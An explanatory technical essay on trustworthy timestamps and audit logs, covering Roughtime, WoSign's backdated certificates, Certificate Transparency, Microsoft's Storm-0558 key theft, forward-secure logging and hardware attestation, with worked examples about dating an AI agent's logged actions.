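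Roughtime is too coarse to replace NTP. Its radius is at least one second, so two events dated this way must be more than two seconds apart before their order is certain. It is more useful as a check. A client can reject any NTP time that falls outside Roughtime's range, which would have excluded the year 2000. A machine that starts with no estimate of the time can also use Roughtime to check an NTS server's certificate, which removes much of the circular dependency.

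The IESG, the IETF's steering group, approved Roughtime as an experimental standard in March 2026, and it was still waiting for publication at the end of that month. The experimental label is appropriate because, as Ladd and Dansarie write, operators still need experience with keeping lists of trusted servers and handling reports before anyone can judge whether the system works in practice.

### What a wrong clock does to an agent's log

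Suppose agent A has a token that expires at 14:00. An engineer revokes it at 13:58, but the database that holds table T accepts any token that hasn't expired, without consulting the login server. The database's clock is ten minutes slow, and the other clocks are right. At 14:03:07 the agent sends a command to delete the table.

The database's clock reads 13:53:07, so the database accepts the expired token and logs the deletion at that time. Its log looks normal because the database used the same slow clock to check the token and date the entry. If an investigator merges this log with the login server's, the deletion appears five minutes before the withdrawal instead of five minutes after it, so the unauthorized deletion looks authorized. The harness's log reveals the error, because the database seems to have received the command ten minutes before the harness sent it.

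The slow clock can also make the database refuse valid tokens. If the agent gets a token at 14:05 that is valid from that moment, the database refuses it because its clock still reads 13:55. A database with a fast clock would refuse tokens that had not yet expired. Kerberos, the system that Windows networks use for logins, by default rejects machines whose clocks differ by more than five minutes, according to Dell's *Troubleshooting the Windows Time Service in Microsoft Windows Servers*. An agent that keeps retrying after such a refusal could leave a series of failed logins that looks like an attack.

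A harness could make these errors easier to find by logging every clock correction, with the server's name, the offset and the delay. Using the figures from the NTP example, an investigator would start with an error of at most 15 milliseconds. If the machine then ran for 1,000 seconds at a drift of 20 ppm, the bound would grow by 20 milliseconds to 35. This bound can serve as one of the two error terms in the ordering rule, as long as the server was right. To check the server, the harness would also need to log readings from several others. European law limits clock error for trading algorithms, but most operators of AI agents can choose whether to keep such records.

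## WoSign: backdated certificates

An accurate clock doesn't stop anyone from recording a false time. In 2016 WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, issued dozens of validly signed certificates dated December 2015. WoSign had a motive to backdate them, because a ban on the hash function they used had taken effect on 1 January 2016.

A certificate authority signs a certificate's hash. If an attacker can make two certificates with the same hash, the authority's signature on the harmless one is also valid for the other. The SHA-1 hash function had become too weak to prevent this, so the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, banned new SHA-1 certificates from the start of 2016. Some customers still had equipment, such as payment terminals, that couldn't handle SHA-1's replacement.

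Browsers enforced the ban by refusing SHA-1 certificates with a validity start date of 1 January 2016 or later. But the certificate authority chooses that date, and *WoSign and StartCom*, Mozilla's record of its investigation, points out that no cryptographic rule ties it to the moment of signing. A browser would therefore accept a SHA-1 certificate that WoSign made in June 2016 and dated December 2015.

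### The Sunday certificates

In June 2016 a researcher at the security company Computest tested a service run by StartCom, an Israeli certificate authority that WoSign had bought without telling Mozilla. The researcher changed one setting in the request and received a new WoSign certificate that used SHA-1 and was dated 20 December 2015.

Mozilla found 62 WoSign certificates with that date, which was a Sunday in China. Staff seemed to issue this type of certificate by hand. Almost all the others of this type dated from working days, mostly during office hours, with a visible lunch break, but the times on the 62 were spread over the full 24 hours. Mozilla thought it highly unlikely that staff had worked around the clock that Sunday, and concluded that WoSign had made the certificates in 2016 or, in a few cases, on the last day of 2015.

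This evidence is circumstantial, but for six of the 62 there was proof. Each contained a signed timestamp from a Certificate Transparency log, a public register of certificates. WoSign needed the timestamp before it could sign the final certificate that contained it, as Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* explains. The dates in that list, in UTC, are:

| Website | WoSign's date | Log's timestamp |
|---|---|---|
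| yffsc.com | 19 December 2015, 20:37 | 4 January 2016, 10:11 |
| congfubao.com | 20 December 2015, 08:29 | 5 January 2016, 05:52 |
| my.xbniao.com | 20 December 2015, 07:48 | 18 January 2016, 05:33 |
| passport.huayingjuhe.com | 20 December 2015, 03:40 | 31 December 2015, 10:24 |
| puxbao.com | 20 December 2015, 07:49 | 31 December 2015, 10:30 |
| modai.cc | 20 December 2015, 12:02 | 31 December 2015, 10:20 |

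The earliest date still fell on the Sunday in China, which is eight hours ahead of UTC. In WoSign's other certificates with such timestamps, the two dates were at most 51 hours apart. The timestamps prove that WoSign backdated all six, but only the first three certainly broke the ban, because WoSign could have signed the other three on 31 December, when SHA-1 was still allowed.

The case of Tyro, an Australian payments company, suggested a motive for backdating. Tyro's old SHA-1 certificate expired on 7 June 2016. The next day, a new one from StartCom appeared in a public log, dated 20 December 2015, a day when StartCom was closed for an upgrade. Mozilla found it more plausible that Tyro had urgently needed a SHA-1 certificate and that StartCom had backdated one. The alternative was that Tyro had bought the certificate six months early, from an authority it had never used, and kept it in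 reserve.

### What WoSign admitted

In its report of 16 September, WoSign (2016) admitted to only eight wrongly issued certificates. It blamed software bugs for the six with log timestamps and for two that Computest had obtained. It said that the rest were normal orders from 2015 and that some customers had come back later for a certificate with the newer hash function.

Three weeks later WoSign changed its account in a new report, which Mozilla's lead investigator summarised in a message titled *WoSign* (Markham, 2016). WoSign admitted to 64 backdated SHA-1 certificates. It had issued some intentionally through a process created for backdating, and bugs had triggered the same process for others. Its chief executive, Richard Wang, had approved the Tyro certificates and would lose his post. The total of 64 equals Mozilla's 62 plus two for Tyro, although Mozilla's issues list still gives "probably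 67".

So the circumstantial evidence had been correct for many certificates for which there was no cryptographic proof. That evidence depended on a large public collection of WoSign's certificates, because otherwise nobody could have known what WoSign normally issued on a Sunday.

### A cut-off date that WoSign could choose

Browser makers now had to reject new WoSign certificates without breaking every website that already had one. On 24 October 2016, Mozilla announced in *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* that Firefox would reject certificates from either authority dated after 21 October. This rule relied on the date written in each certificate, which WoSign had falsified before, so Mozilla warned that it would permanently remove both authorities if it discovered any more backdating to get around the rule.

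Apple at first used a better test, which WoSign could not evade by backdating certificates. According to Apple's *Lists of available trusted root certificates in macOS*, its products would accept existing certificates from one WoSign issuing authority only if they had appeared in public logs by 19 September 2016. But for a later, broader block, Apple also relied on the date in the certificate.

Google combined the two approaches. Whalley (2016) announced in *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* that Chrome would reject certificates issued after 21 October and accept older ones only if they met Google's logging policy or belonged to certain known customers. Chrome stopped accepting these too in September 2017, as Google (2017) had announced that July. Microsoft (2017) set a cut-off of 26 September 2017, again based on the date in the certificate.

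Ristic (2017) notes that without a widely used public log, no one can verify the dates in a certificate. WoSign's signature proved only that WoSign had approved the date. To check the date itself, a verifier needs evidence that the signer doesn't control.

### Linked timestamps

Cryptographers had worked on this problem long before WoSign. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, wanted a timestamping service that could not issue a false time even if it tried. Their main scheme puts every request into a chain. Suppose a client makes the 42nd request:

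1. The client computes the document's hash and sends it to the service with a client number. The document itself stays private.
2. The service adds the sequence number 42, the time and a link, and signs the result. The link contains the time, client number and document hash from request 41, together with a hash of request 41's own link.
3. When request 43 arrives, the service tells the client who made it.
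4. If someone later challenges the timestamp, the challenger recomputes the document's hash and checks the service's signature. The challenger can then ask client 43 for the next timestamp, which must contain the hash from request 42, and continue along the chain in either direction.

The service cannot insert a backdated document between requests 42 and 43 without changing a timestamp that client 43 already holds. It also cannot give a document a future date, because it would need hashes from requests that nobody has made yet.

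In the one remaining attack, the service and its accomplices could prepare a chain of false timestamps long enough to outlast the most suspicious challenger. Publishing part of the chain makes this much harder, because a forger would also have to replace the published copies. *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) reports that Surety, a company that has used the scheme since 1995, prints its current hash in the *New York Times*. A hash in a newspaper can only settle dates to within the time between two printings.

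Haber and Stornetta's other scheme needs no central service. The document's hash determines which clients must sign the timestamp, so a forger can't choose accomplices. If half of all clients were willing to cheat and the scheme required 40 signatures, a forger would have to try about a trillion hashes to find one that selected only dishonest clients. However, many clients must be available to sign at short notice.

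Both schemes depend on the hash function. Haber and Stornetta warn that if somebody breaks it, every timestamp made with it becomes doubtful, including the old ones. They propose timestamping the old timestamp again with a stronger function before the break. This preserves the original date, because nobody could yet have forged the old timestamp when it was renewed.

### Timestamp tokens

The standard protocol for timestamps, RFC 3161, is simpler and requires more trust. As Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, define it, a timestamping authority signs each token separately, without links between them:

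1. The requester computes the hash of some data and sends it to the authority, usually with a nonce.
2. The authority checks that the hash has the right length. It never sees the data.
3. The authority returns a token containing the hash, the time, a serial number and the nonce. It signs the token with a key that it uses for nothing else.
4. The requester checks the signature, the hash and the nonce, and makes sure that nobody has revoked the authority's certificate.

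Anyone with the data and the token can recompute the hash and check the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the data existed by the stated time, provided the authority was honest and its clock was right. The token doesn't identify the requester, so it doesn't help with attribution.

A token can also include its accuracy, which Adams and colleagues use as the error bound when they apply the ordering rule to two tokens. An authority can make the rule unnecessary for its own tokens by guaranteeing that their times follow the order in which it made them.

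An authority that lies can sign a token with any time it likes, as WoSign did with its certificates. If someone steals the authority's private key, they can do the same, and people can no longer rely on any token signed with that key, even a genuine one from years earlier. A complete record of the tokens the authority issued may help separate the genuine ones from the forgeries. Getting tokens from two authorities is another precaution, since a forger would need both keys. An authority that merely retires a key must state the reason when it revokes the certificate, because otherwise its old tokens become invalid too.

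### Bracketing an event from both sides

A timestamp token alone would not have exposed WoSign's backdating. A token obtained in June 2016 would have proved only that the certificate existed by then, which is consistent with a date of December 2015. A verifier could have refused to accept the December date without a token from that month, but proving the date false would have required evidence that the certificate did not yet exist in December.

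The six certificates contained timestamps signed by logs. WoSign could not have predicted a log's signature, so it must have made the certificates after the logs signed the timestamps. Any recent value that nobody could have known in advance can likewise show that a record containing it was made after the value appeared. NIST, for example, has run a public service that publishes a new random number every minute.

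Suppose agent A is about to delete table T and the database signs a receipt for every command:

| Time (UTC) | Step |
|---|---|
| 14:03:00 | A public service publishes a random number |
| Unknown | The harness sends the delete command with this number in it |
| Unknown | The database deletes the table and signs a receipt that includes the command |
| 14:03:20 | A timestamping authority signs a token for the receipt, accurate to 1 second |

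The harness could not have sent the command before 14:03:00, because nobody knew the number until then. The receipt existed by 14:03:21, the latest time the authority could have made the token. If the database's receipt is accurate, the deletion happened within those 21 seconds, whatever the harness and database clocks showed.

The number has to be part of the command. If the harness put it only in its own log entry, the 21 seconds would apply to when the entry was written, and the agent might have deleted the table an hour earlier. Haber and Stornetta make the same point about documents. They give a telephone call as an example of an event whose time can be bounded on both sides, if the telephone exchange requires linking information from the previous call to start it and passes on new information when it ends.

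The interval still depends on trusting the publisher of the random number and the timestamping authority. Someone who learned the number early could have sent the command before 14:03:00, and a false token from the authority could move the end of the interval.

### Certificate Transparency

Google's engineers designed Certificate Transparency to let outsiders see which certificates an authority had issued. The authority sends a preliminary version of a certificate to a log, which returns a signed timestamp as a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, typically a day. The authority puts the timestamp into the final certificate, where a browser can check it.

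The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure in which hashes are combined in pairs until only one, the root, is left. The log's operator signs each new root and publishes it. A real log uses 256-bit hashes, but a toy version is easier to follow. Let every hash be a number from 0 to 99, and combine a left hash L and a right hash R by taking the last two digits of 3L + 7R. Four certificates, A to D, have the hashes 12, 47, 30 and 81:

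```
            94
          /    \
        65      57
       /  \    /  \
     12   47  30   81
     A    B   C    D
```

The hash above A and B is 65, because 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365. The hash above C and D is 57, because 3 × 30 + 7 × 81 = 657. The root is 94, because 3 × 65 + 7 × 57 = 594.

An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the tree. To prove this for C, the log supplies only 81 and 65. A verifier who has C and the signed root combines C's hash, 30, with 81 to get 57, then combines 65 with 57 to get 94, which matches the signed root. If someone had changed C so that its hash was 31, the verifier would get 60 and then 15, and the proof would fail. The proof grows slowly with the size of the log, so a log with a million certificates supplies only about 20 hashes.

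A consistency proof shows that the log has added entries without changing the old ones. Suppose certificates E and F arrive, with hashes 20 and 66. They combine to 22, and the new root is 36, because 3 × 94 + 7 × 22 = 436. A verifier who kept the old root needs only the number 22 to confirm that the new tree contains the old one. (Other tree sizes can require more hashes.)

If the operator had secretly changed B's hash to 48, the new root would be 99. With two-digit hashes the operator could still cheat by supplying 31 instead of 22, since 3 × 94 + 7 × 31 = 499. With real hashes, nobody can feasibly find such a number.

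Neither proof shows that a certificate is legitimate, so programs called monitors download every log entry and look for problems. A website's owner can use a monitor to find certificates they never requested. A monitor can also compare each certificate's date with the log's timestamp, much as Mozilla did with WoSign.

Only the log's operator vouches for its timestamp. An operator could also break its promise to add a certificate, or show one tree to browsers and another to monitors. Each tree would pass its own consistency proofs, so people could detect the deception only by comparing roots. Using several independent logs reduces these risks. Wilson's *WoSign*, Mozilla's list of conditions for readmission, required every certificate to include timestamps from at least one Google log and one non-Google log. The non-Google log was not supposed to be WoSign's own. WoSign's written rules also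 had to prohibit backdating by more than a day.

Logs also can't reveal a certificate that nobody submits to them. Fifty-six of the 62 Sunday certificates contained no log timestamp, because in 2016 Chrome expected one only for a special class of certificate. Since 2018 Chrome has required timestamps for all new certificates from public authorities.

### Logs that outlast their certificates

Organisations often keep signed logs for years, while the certificates behind the signatures may now last only months. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to shorten the maximum life of web certificates in stages:

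| Date of issue | Maximum validity |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

This schedule covers only web server certificates from public certificate authorities. It doesn't apply to certificates for signing documents, email or timestamp tokens, or to those that a company issues through its own private authority. Certificates for signing software have a separate limit, which fell from 39 months to 460 days on 1 March 2026.

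The change therefore matters most to an organisation that signs its logs with its web server's existing certificate. A certificate issued on 1 December 2026 can last only until June 2027. After it expires, the log is unchanged and the signature still works, but a later reader can no longer assume that the signer signed while the certificate was valid. If each certificate lasted 47 days, an organisation would need about 78 in ten years. It would need fewer if it used certificates meant for signing documents, or certificates from a private authority that outsiders are willing to trust.

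With any of these certificates, the organisation can get a timestamp token for each signature soon after making it. Adams and colleagues describe how to check such a signature years later. The time in the token must fall within the certificate's validity period and before any revocation. The reader needs the old certificate and its revocation records to check this, so the organisation should store them with the log.

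The check can accept a signature made with a stolen key. If a thief stole the key on 10 May and the owner revoked the certificate on 1 June, a signature that the thief made and timestamped on 20 May would pass. Adams and colleagues suggest that the rules for accepting signatures can give owners a fixed period to report a stolen key, and a signature may not be reliable until that period has ended.

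The timestamping authority's certificate also expires eventually, so the organisation has to get a new token covering the old one before that happens. It may have to act sooner if a browser or operating system stops trusting the authority behind a certificate. When Apple removed some older root certificates, DigiCert, a certificate authority, told customers who needed Apple to trust their signatures to sign their documents and software again. Signing again is not enough for a log, because the new signature shows only that the log existed on the day it was signed again. The organisation also has to keep the old signature and its tokens, because they are the evidence for the original date.

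## Microsoft's stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, intruders used a key they had stolen from Microsoft to sign false identities and read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and says it operates from China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and private-sector experts, counts 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims. Among them were the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

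### A valid token with a false name

When someone logs in to an online service, a login server checks their password and issues a token, a short signed statement of who they are. Their browser then presents the token to other servers, such as the mail server, so they don't have to type the password again. The login server signs each token with a private key, known as the signing key, and the other servers check the signature. Sophos' *Microsoft hit by Storm season* explains that this lets any server check a token without a constantly updated list of genuine ones. But anyone who copies the signing key can make a token for any user without using a password or contacting the login server.

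The stolen key should have worked only for personal accounts, because Microsoft used a separate login system and separate keys for businesses and governments. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how the separation failed. In 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys of both systems in one shared list, for programs that served both kinds of customer. These programs had to check both that the signature was valid and that the key belonged to the right system, but Microsoft's software library checked only the signature. Engineers moved the mail system to the shared list in 2022 and wrongly assumed that the library did both checks, so the mail system accepted personal-account keys for business mail.

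The tokens carried a false identity but passed the signature check because they were signed with a genuine Microsoft key. The mail system accepted that signature as proof that the mailbox's owner had logged in.

The key was also old. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff had replaced consumer signing keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to the procedure. Microsoft had no automatic alert for keys that were too old.

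### The log that revealed the intrusion

The State Department's security team noticed unusual access to its mail on 15 June 2023. The next day it received several alerts from a rule it had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used the MailItemsAccessed log, which tracks access to mailboxes, to compare the applications that opened mailboxes with those that normally did. The forged tokens gave the intruders the identities of real users, so user names would have been little help. The rule had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

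Few, if any, other victims could have done this, because MailItemsAccessed came only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft switched on the extra logging for victims who lacked it, but couldn't supply records it had never collected. The missing records also made the dates of the intrusion uncertain. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the group had accessed its data on 21 June, but logs later showed access on 6 June. Microsoft had published 15 May as the start of the whole campaign, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that an earlier start couldn't be ruled out, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days.

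Microsoft at first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or tokens, or had broken into users' devices. On its advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices, which turned out to be irrelevant. On 26 June Microsoft discovered that the tokens carried signatures from the 2016 key. (The Board's chronology has Microsoft disabling the key on 24 June, two days before this discovery, and does not explain the order.)

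The key was old enough that Microsoft's login servers should no longer have been signing tokens with it, so Microsoft could treat any use of the key as the intruders' work and search its logs for more victims. If the servers had still been using the key every day, the forged tokens would have been mixed with millions of genuine ones whose signatures were equally valid.

### A theft without a date

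Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key, ranging from an insider who stole it when Microsoft created it to a quantum computer that could break the cryptography. In September 2023 Microsoft said the most probable explanation was that a signing program had crashed in April 2021 and that the crash dump, an automatic snapshot of the program's memory, had included the key. According to this explanation, staff then moved the crash dump to a less protected network, which the group could reach through an engineer's account. Microsoft had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough.

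In March 2024 Microsoft corrected this account, because it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It had told the Cyber Safety Review Board about the error four months earlier. Its leading hypothesis was still that staff mistakes had let the key out of the signing system and that the group had then reached it through the engineer's account. The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the key was stolen. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) still refers only to methods that "we suspect the actor used". Its July 2026 announcement of the same title doesn't mention the theft.

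The evidence for the leading hypothesis is weak. Microsoft told the Board that Storm-0558 had been inside its corporate network between April and August 2021 and had looked for information about identity systems. This shows that the group had a motive and some opportunity to steal the key, but not that the key was on that network. If the hypothesis is right, the theft probably happened in those months. Otherwise it could have happened at any time between the key's creation in 2016 and its first known misuse in May 2023.

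### Why the date matters

A server checks a login token when someone uses it, so disabling the key stops the forgeries whatever the date of the theft. People may need to check the signatures on an audit log years later, and then the date matters a great deal. Suppose a harness signs its log entries with a private key. A thief copies the key on 12 March, and the harness's operator discovers the theft on 2 April. An investigator later finds three entries, all with valid signatures:

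| Entry | Date in the entry | Outside evidence of the date | Who really signed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March | Another company received its hash on 3 March | The harness |
| 2 | 5 March | None | The thief, on 25 March |
| 3 | 20 March | Another company received its hash on 20 March | The harness |

The investigator can't see the last column. If other evidence dates the theft to 12 March, entry 1 is safe because it existed nine days before the thief had the key. Entry 2 also appears to predate the theft, but the only evidence for that date is the entry itself. Entry 3 is genuine and certainly existed on 20 March, but its signature can't prove that it came from the harness, because by then the thief could have signed it too.

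So the investigator can rely on a signature only if something other than the key shows that the signature existed before the *earliest* time the key could have been stolen. A timestamp token can provide this evidence. The date of discovery, 2 April, is too late to use as the cut-off.

If the investigator knows only that the theft happened after 1 January, when the operator created the key, entry 1 becomes doubtful too, although the entry itself has not changed. If a log-signing key had a history like that of Microsoft's 2016 key, the same reasoning would cast doubt on about seven years of entries.

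### Forward-secure logging

Bellare and Yee proposed a partial remedy in 1997: change the key regularly, in such a way that a thief who steals today's key can't work out yesterday's. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a cheap method for a machine that an attacker might take over. Their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps:

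1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere agree on a secret starting key.
2. The logging machine adds each new entry to a hash chain and uses the current key to compute a check value for it.
3. It hashes the current key to get the next one, then permanently erases the current key.
4. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can recompute every later key and verify the whole log.

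The protection depends on the hash being a one-way function, which is easy to compute forwards but not backwards. As a toy version, let each day's key be the last two digits of the previous day's key squared:

| Day | Key | Calculation of the next key |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 37 | 37 × 37 = 1,369 |
| 11 March | 69 | 69 × 69 = 4,761 |
| 12 March | 61 | 61 × 61 = 3,721 |
| 13 March | 21 | 21 × 21 = 441 |

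A thief who steals the key 61 on 12 March can calculate 21 and every key after it. Finding the previous key is harder, because 19, 31, 69 and 81 all have squares that end in 61. The thief could try all four with numbers this small, but nobody can feasibly find the earlier key with a real hash.

If the harness had used a scheme like this with a new key each day, the thief could not have forged entry 2, because that required the key for 5 March, which the harness had erased a week before the theft. Entry 1 would be safe even if no other company had received its hash. But entry 3 would still be doubtful, because the thief could calculate the key for 20 March. Entries written earlier on 12 March would also be exposed, since they used the stolen key. Schneier and Kelsey reduce this last risk by changing the key after every entry.

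Under the scheme, a thief can still delete old entries, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion the next time it checks the log, because the thief can't make replacements. To prevent deletion, Schneier and Kelsey recommend a medium that nobody can rewrite, such as a paper printout. They also point out that a machine with a fast, reliable connection can simply send each new entry to the trusted machine immediately.

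Another weakness is that anyone with the trusted machine's starting key could forge the log as well as check it. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) addresses this by using public-key cryptography to separate creating a log from verifying it.

Forward security removes the need for outside evidence of when each entry was made, but the investigator still needs to know when the theft happened. If the thief had actually taken the key on 4 March, entry 2 could be forged. The log may not show when the theft happened, because an intruder who controls the machine can leave out the break-in. Schneier and Kelsey warn that a careful intruder might record a fake attack hours after the real one. An investigator who believed that record would trust the entries forged in between.

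The method also wouldn't have stopped Storm-0558, which wanted currently valid tokens. A thief with one key in the chain can calculate all the later ones. To lock the thief out, the operator has to generate a new key at random and make every server reject the old one. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends doing this automatically and often, for example every month. If Microsoft had done so, a key stolen in 2021 would have been useless by 2023.

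### Keys in secure hardware

A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that stores a private key and makes signatures internally. Other programs send it data to sign and get back a signature, but never receive the key. If Microsoft's leading hypothesis is right, an HSM would probably have prevented the theft, because a snapshot of the signing program's memory would not have contained the key. Hardware can also help with forward security, which fails if an old key survives in a crash dump or a backup after the machine has supposedly erased it. (Some devices have keys built in for a different purpose, to prove which device they are.)

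An intruder who controls the program that sends requests to an HSM can still have it sign false entries, including backdated ones. The intruder can no longer do this once the operator shuts them out, whereas a thief with a copy of the key can keep signing anywhere. An HSM that records every request would also give investigators a list of the signatures made during the break-in.

After the intrusion, Microsoft replaced its signing keys in 2023 and updated its library to check which system a key belongs to. By September 2024 it was generating, storing and automatically replacing the keys for both login systems in HSMs, according to a company statement quoted by TechTarget. By April 2025 it had also moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which use hardware to shield a program's memory from the rest of the cloud. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry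 group, reports that Microsoft's Mark Russinovich described the aim as protecting the company's data from its own infrastructure.

About 95% of the signing machines for business accounts run on confidential computing, according to a progress page that draws on Microsoft's November 2025 report. The page also says that Microsoft's standard libraries check more than 94% of the business system's tokens within the company, up from 90% in April. Using standard libraries matters because the 2023 flaw came from a check that one team had left out. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three of the security programme's objectives have reached their target and three more are nearly complete. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) adds a goal of moving critical products to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2029. These are all Microsoft's own figures, and most measure how widely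 it has installed a protection rather than how well it works.

Stateful validation is the change that bears most directly on forged tokens. The login system records every token it issues, and servers check tokens against that record. A forged token would fail this check even with a valid signature, because the login system never issued it. The Board reports that Google had already rebuilt its identity system to rely on such records where possible. The method is less convenient than checking signatures alone, because servers again need access to the record, and the Board notes that it doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins. Microsoft claims "high coverage for critical tokens" on its progress page but gives no percentage.

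Microsoft also now requires its services to keep security logs for at least two years. That might not have been enough to date the theft of the 2016 key, because by the time the State Department raised the alarm in June 2023, a two-year log would no longer have covered April or May 2021. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends keeping records of access to a signing key for as long as the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

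## Hardware attestation: proving which device and software acted

An HSM can stop an intruder from copying a private key, but its signatures don't show which program requested them. Attestation provides some of this information. A chip records what software a machine loads and signs a report of it, and someone elsewhere can check the report before relying on the machine's requests or logs.

The chip is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which many laptops and servers contain. Its specification, the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library*, became an international standard in 2015.

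### A measured start-up

A computer starts in stages. Its firmware, the built-in software that runs first, loads a boot loader, which loads the operating system, which loads everything else. In a measured start-up, each component hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash, known as a measurement, to the TPM. The TPM keeps the result in a register that software can't simply overwrite. Software can only "extend" the register, an operation that Haab (2025), in *Trusted Platform Module (TPM)*, defines as

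new value = hash(old value followed by measurement).

This example uses the same toy hash as the Certificate Transparency example. The register starts at 0, and each new value is the last two digits of 3 times the old value plus 7 times the measurement.

| Component | Measurement | Calculation | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | 12 | 3 × 0 + 7 × 12 = 84 | 84 |
| Operating system | 47 | 3 × 84 + 7 × 47 = 581 | 81 |
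| Harness | 30 | 3 × 81 + 7 × 30 = 453 | 53 |
| Model weights | 25 | 3 × 53 + 7 × 25 = 334 | 34 |

If someone alters the harness so that its measurement is 31, the register ends at 55 instead of 34. The altered harness can't remove this evidence, because the operating system recorded its hash before running it. The harness could send the TPM more measurements, but with a real hash function, nobody can feasibly find one that restores the expected value.

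Two weaknesses remain. Nothing measures the first piece of firmware, so everyone has to trust it. The register also stays the same if an attacker takes over a program that is already running.

Checking a machine from elsewhere takes five steps:

1. The verifier sends a new nonce as a challenge.
2. The TPM signs the register values together with the challenge, its firmware version, its clock and its counts of restarts.
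3. The machine returns the signed report and an event log that lists each measurement.
4. The verifier checks the signature, repeats the register calculation from the event log and makes sure that the results match.
5. The verifier compares each measurement with the expected one.

The fresh challenge prevents a machine from resending a report made before someone altered its software. The event log can be stored in an ordinary file because the verifier checks it against the registers, as the UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry* explains. For the last step, TianoCore's *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation* describes a list of reference measurements supplied by the computer's manufacturer. An AI company would have to provide a similar list for its harness and model weights, at least to an auditor.

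### From the signature to the manufacturer

A verifier can trust a signed report only if the signing key belongs to a real chip. The manufacturer gives each TPM a unique built-in key and issues a certificate for it. The TPM generally signs its reports with a second key, partly so that different verifiers can't track the machine by its built-in key. Before certifying the second key, a certificate authority checks the manufacturer's certificate and sends the chip an encrypted secret that only a chip with both keys can recover. The verifier can then rely on the authority's certificate.

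This chain identifies a chip but doesn't show that the chip is in the machine at the other end of the connection. A compromised machine could forward the challenge to an uncompromised one and return that machine's report as its own. The verifier can guard against this by requiring the report to include the public key that secures the connection.

### The chip's clock and counters

The TPM has no idea what time it is in UTC. tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock*, a manual for one of the programs that read the chip, lists what it measures instead:

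| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Time | Milliseconds since the chip last powered on |
| Clock | Milliseconds the chip has spent powered on since someone last cleared it |
| Reset count | Full restarts since someone last cleared the chip |
| Restart count | Interruptions such as suspending and resuming, since the last full restart |
| Safe | Whether the chip can rule out having reported a later clock value before |

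The manual's sample clock value is 13,673,142 milliseconds, or about 3 hours and 48 minutes. The chip can also sign these values, according to Arch Linux's *tpm2_gettime*.

An investigator can convert elapsed time to UTC if the verifier recorded when it sent its challenge. Suppose the challenge left at 14:00:00 UTC and the report containing that sample value arrived at 14:00:02. Later, the harness has the TPM sign the hash of its log entry about table T. The signed clock value is 13,860,142, and the reset and restart counts haven't changed. The chip therefore signed the entry 187 seconds after it produced the report, between 14:03:07 and 14:03:09. If its clock could be 1% fast or slow, the interval widens by about two seconds at each end. This interval dates the signature on the entry, not the deletion.

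If the reset count has gone up, the investigator can't do this calculation, because the chip doesn't measure how long the machine was off.

A TPM can also help reveal missing entries. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) defines counters that never go backwards, even if someone deletes one and creates another with the same name. A harness could give each log entry the next number and have the chip sign it, so that a gap would suggest a deleted entry. But some counters save their value only occasionally, and after a sudden power cut the chip skips to the highest number it might already have used. In the specification's example (converted from hexadecimal), the counter goes from 95,137 to 98,303. Such a gap can be innocent, but someone could also cut the power deliberately to hide a few deleted entries.

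### Attesting an AI agent

For an AI agent, the measurements must cover the model weights, the harness and the settings, such as the agent's standing instructions and list of tools. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, offers no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches the description. A signed measurement of the weights can provide that guarantee. The paper describes a proposal to put a hash of the model's parameters and its software version into the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity.

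A TPM records what a machine loaded but doesn't protect it afterwards. Many proposals for AI therefore use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates a program, encrypts its memory and signs its own attestation reports. Intel and AMD offer TEEs large enough for a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia offers one for the graphics processors that run AI models.

The harness can connect an attestation report to individual actions by creating a private key inside the TEE when it starts and including the matching public key in the report. It then signs every log entry with the private key. If the TEE works, a valid signature shows that the entry came from this harness, on this processor, with these weights loaded. Each agent instance would need its own key.

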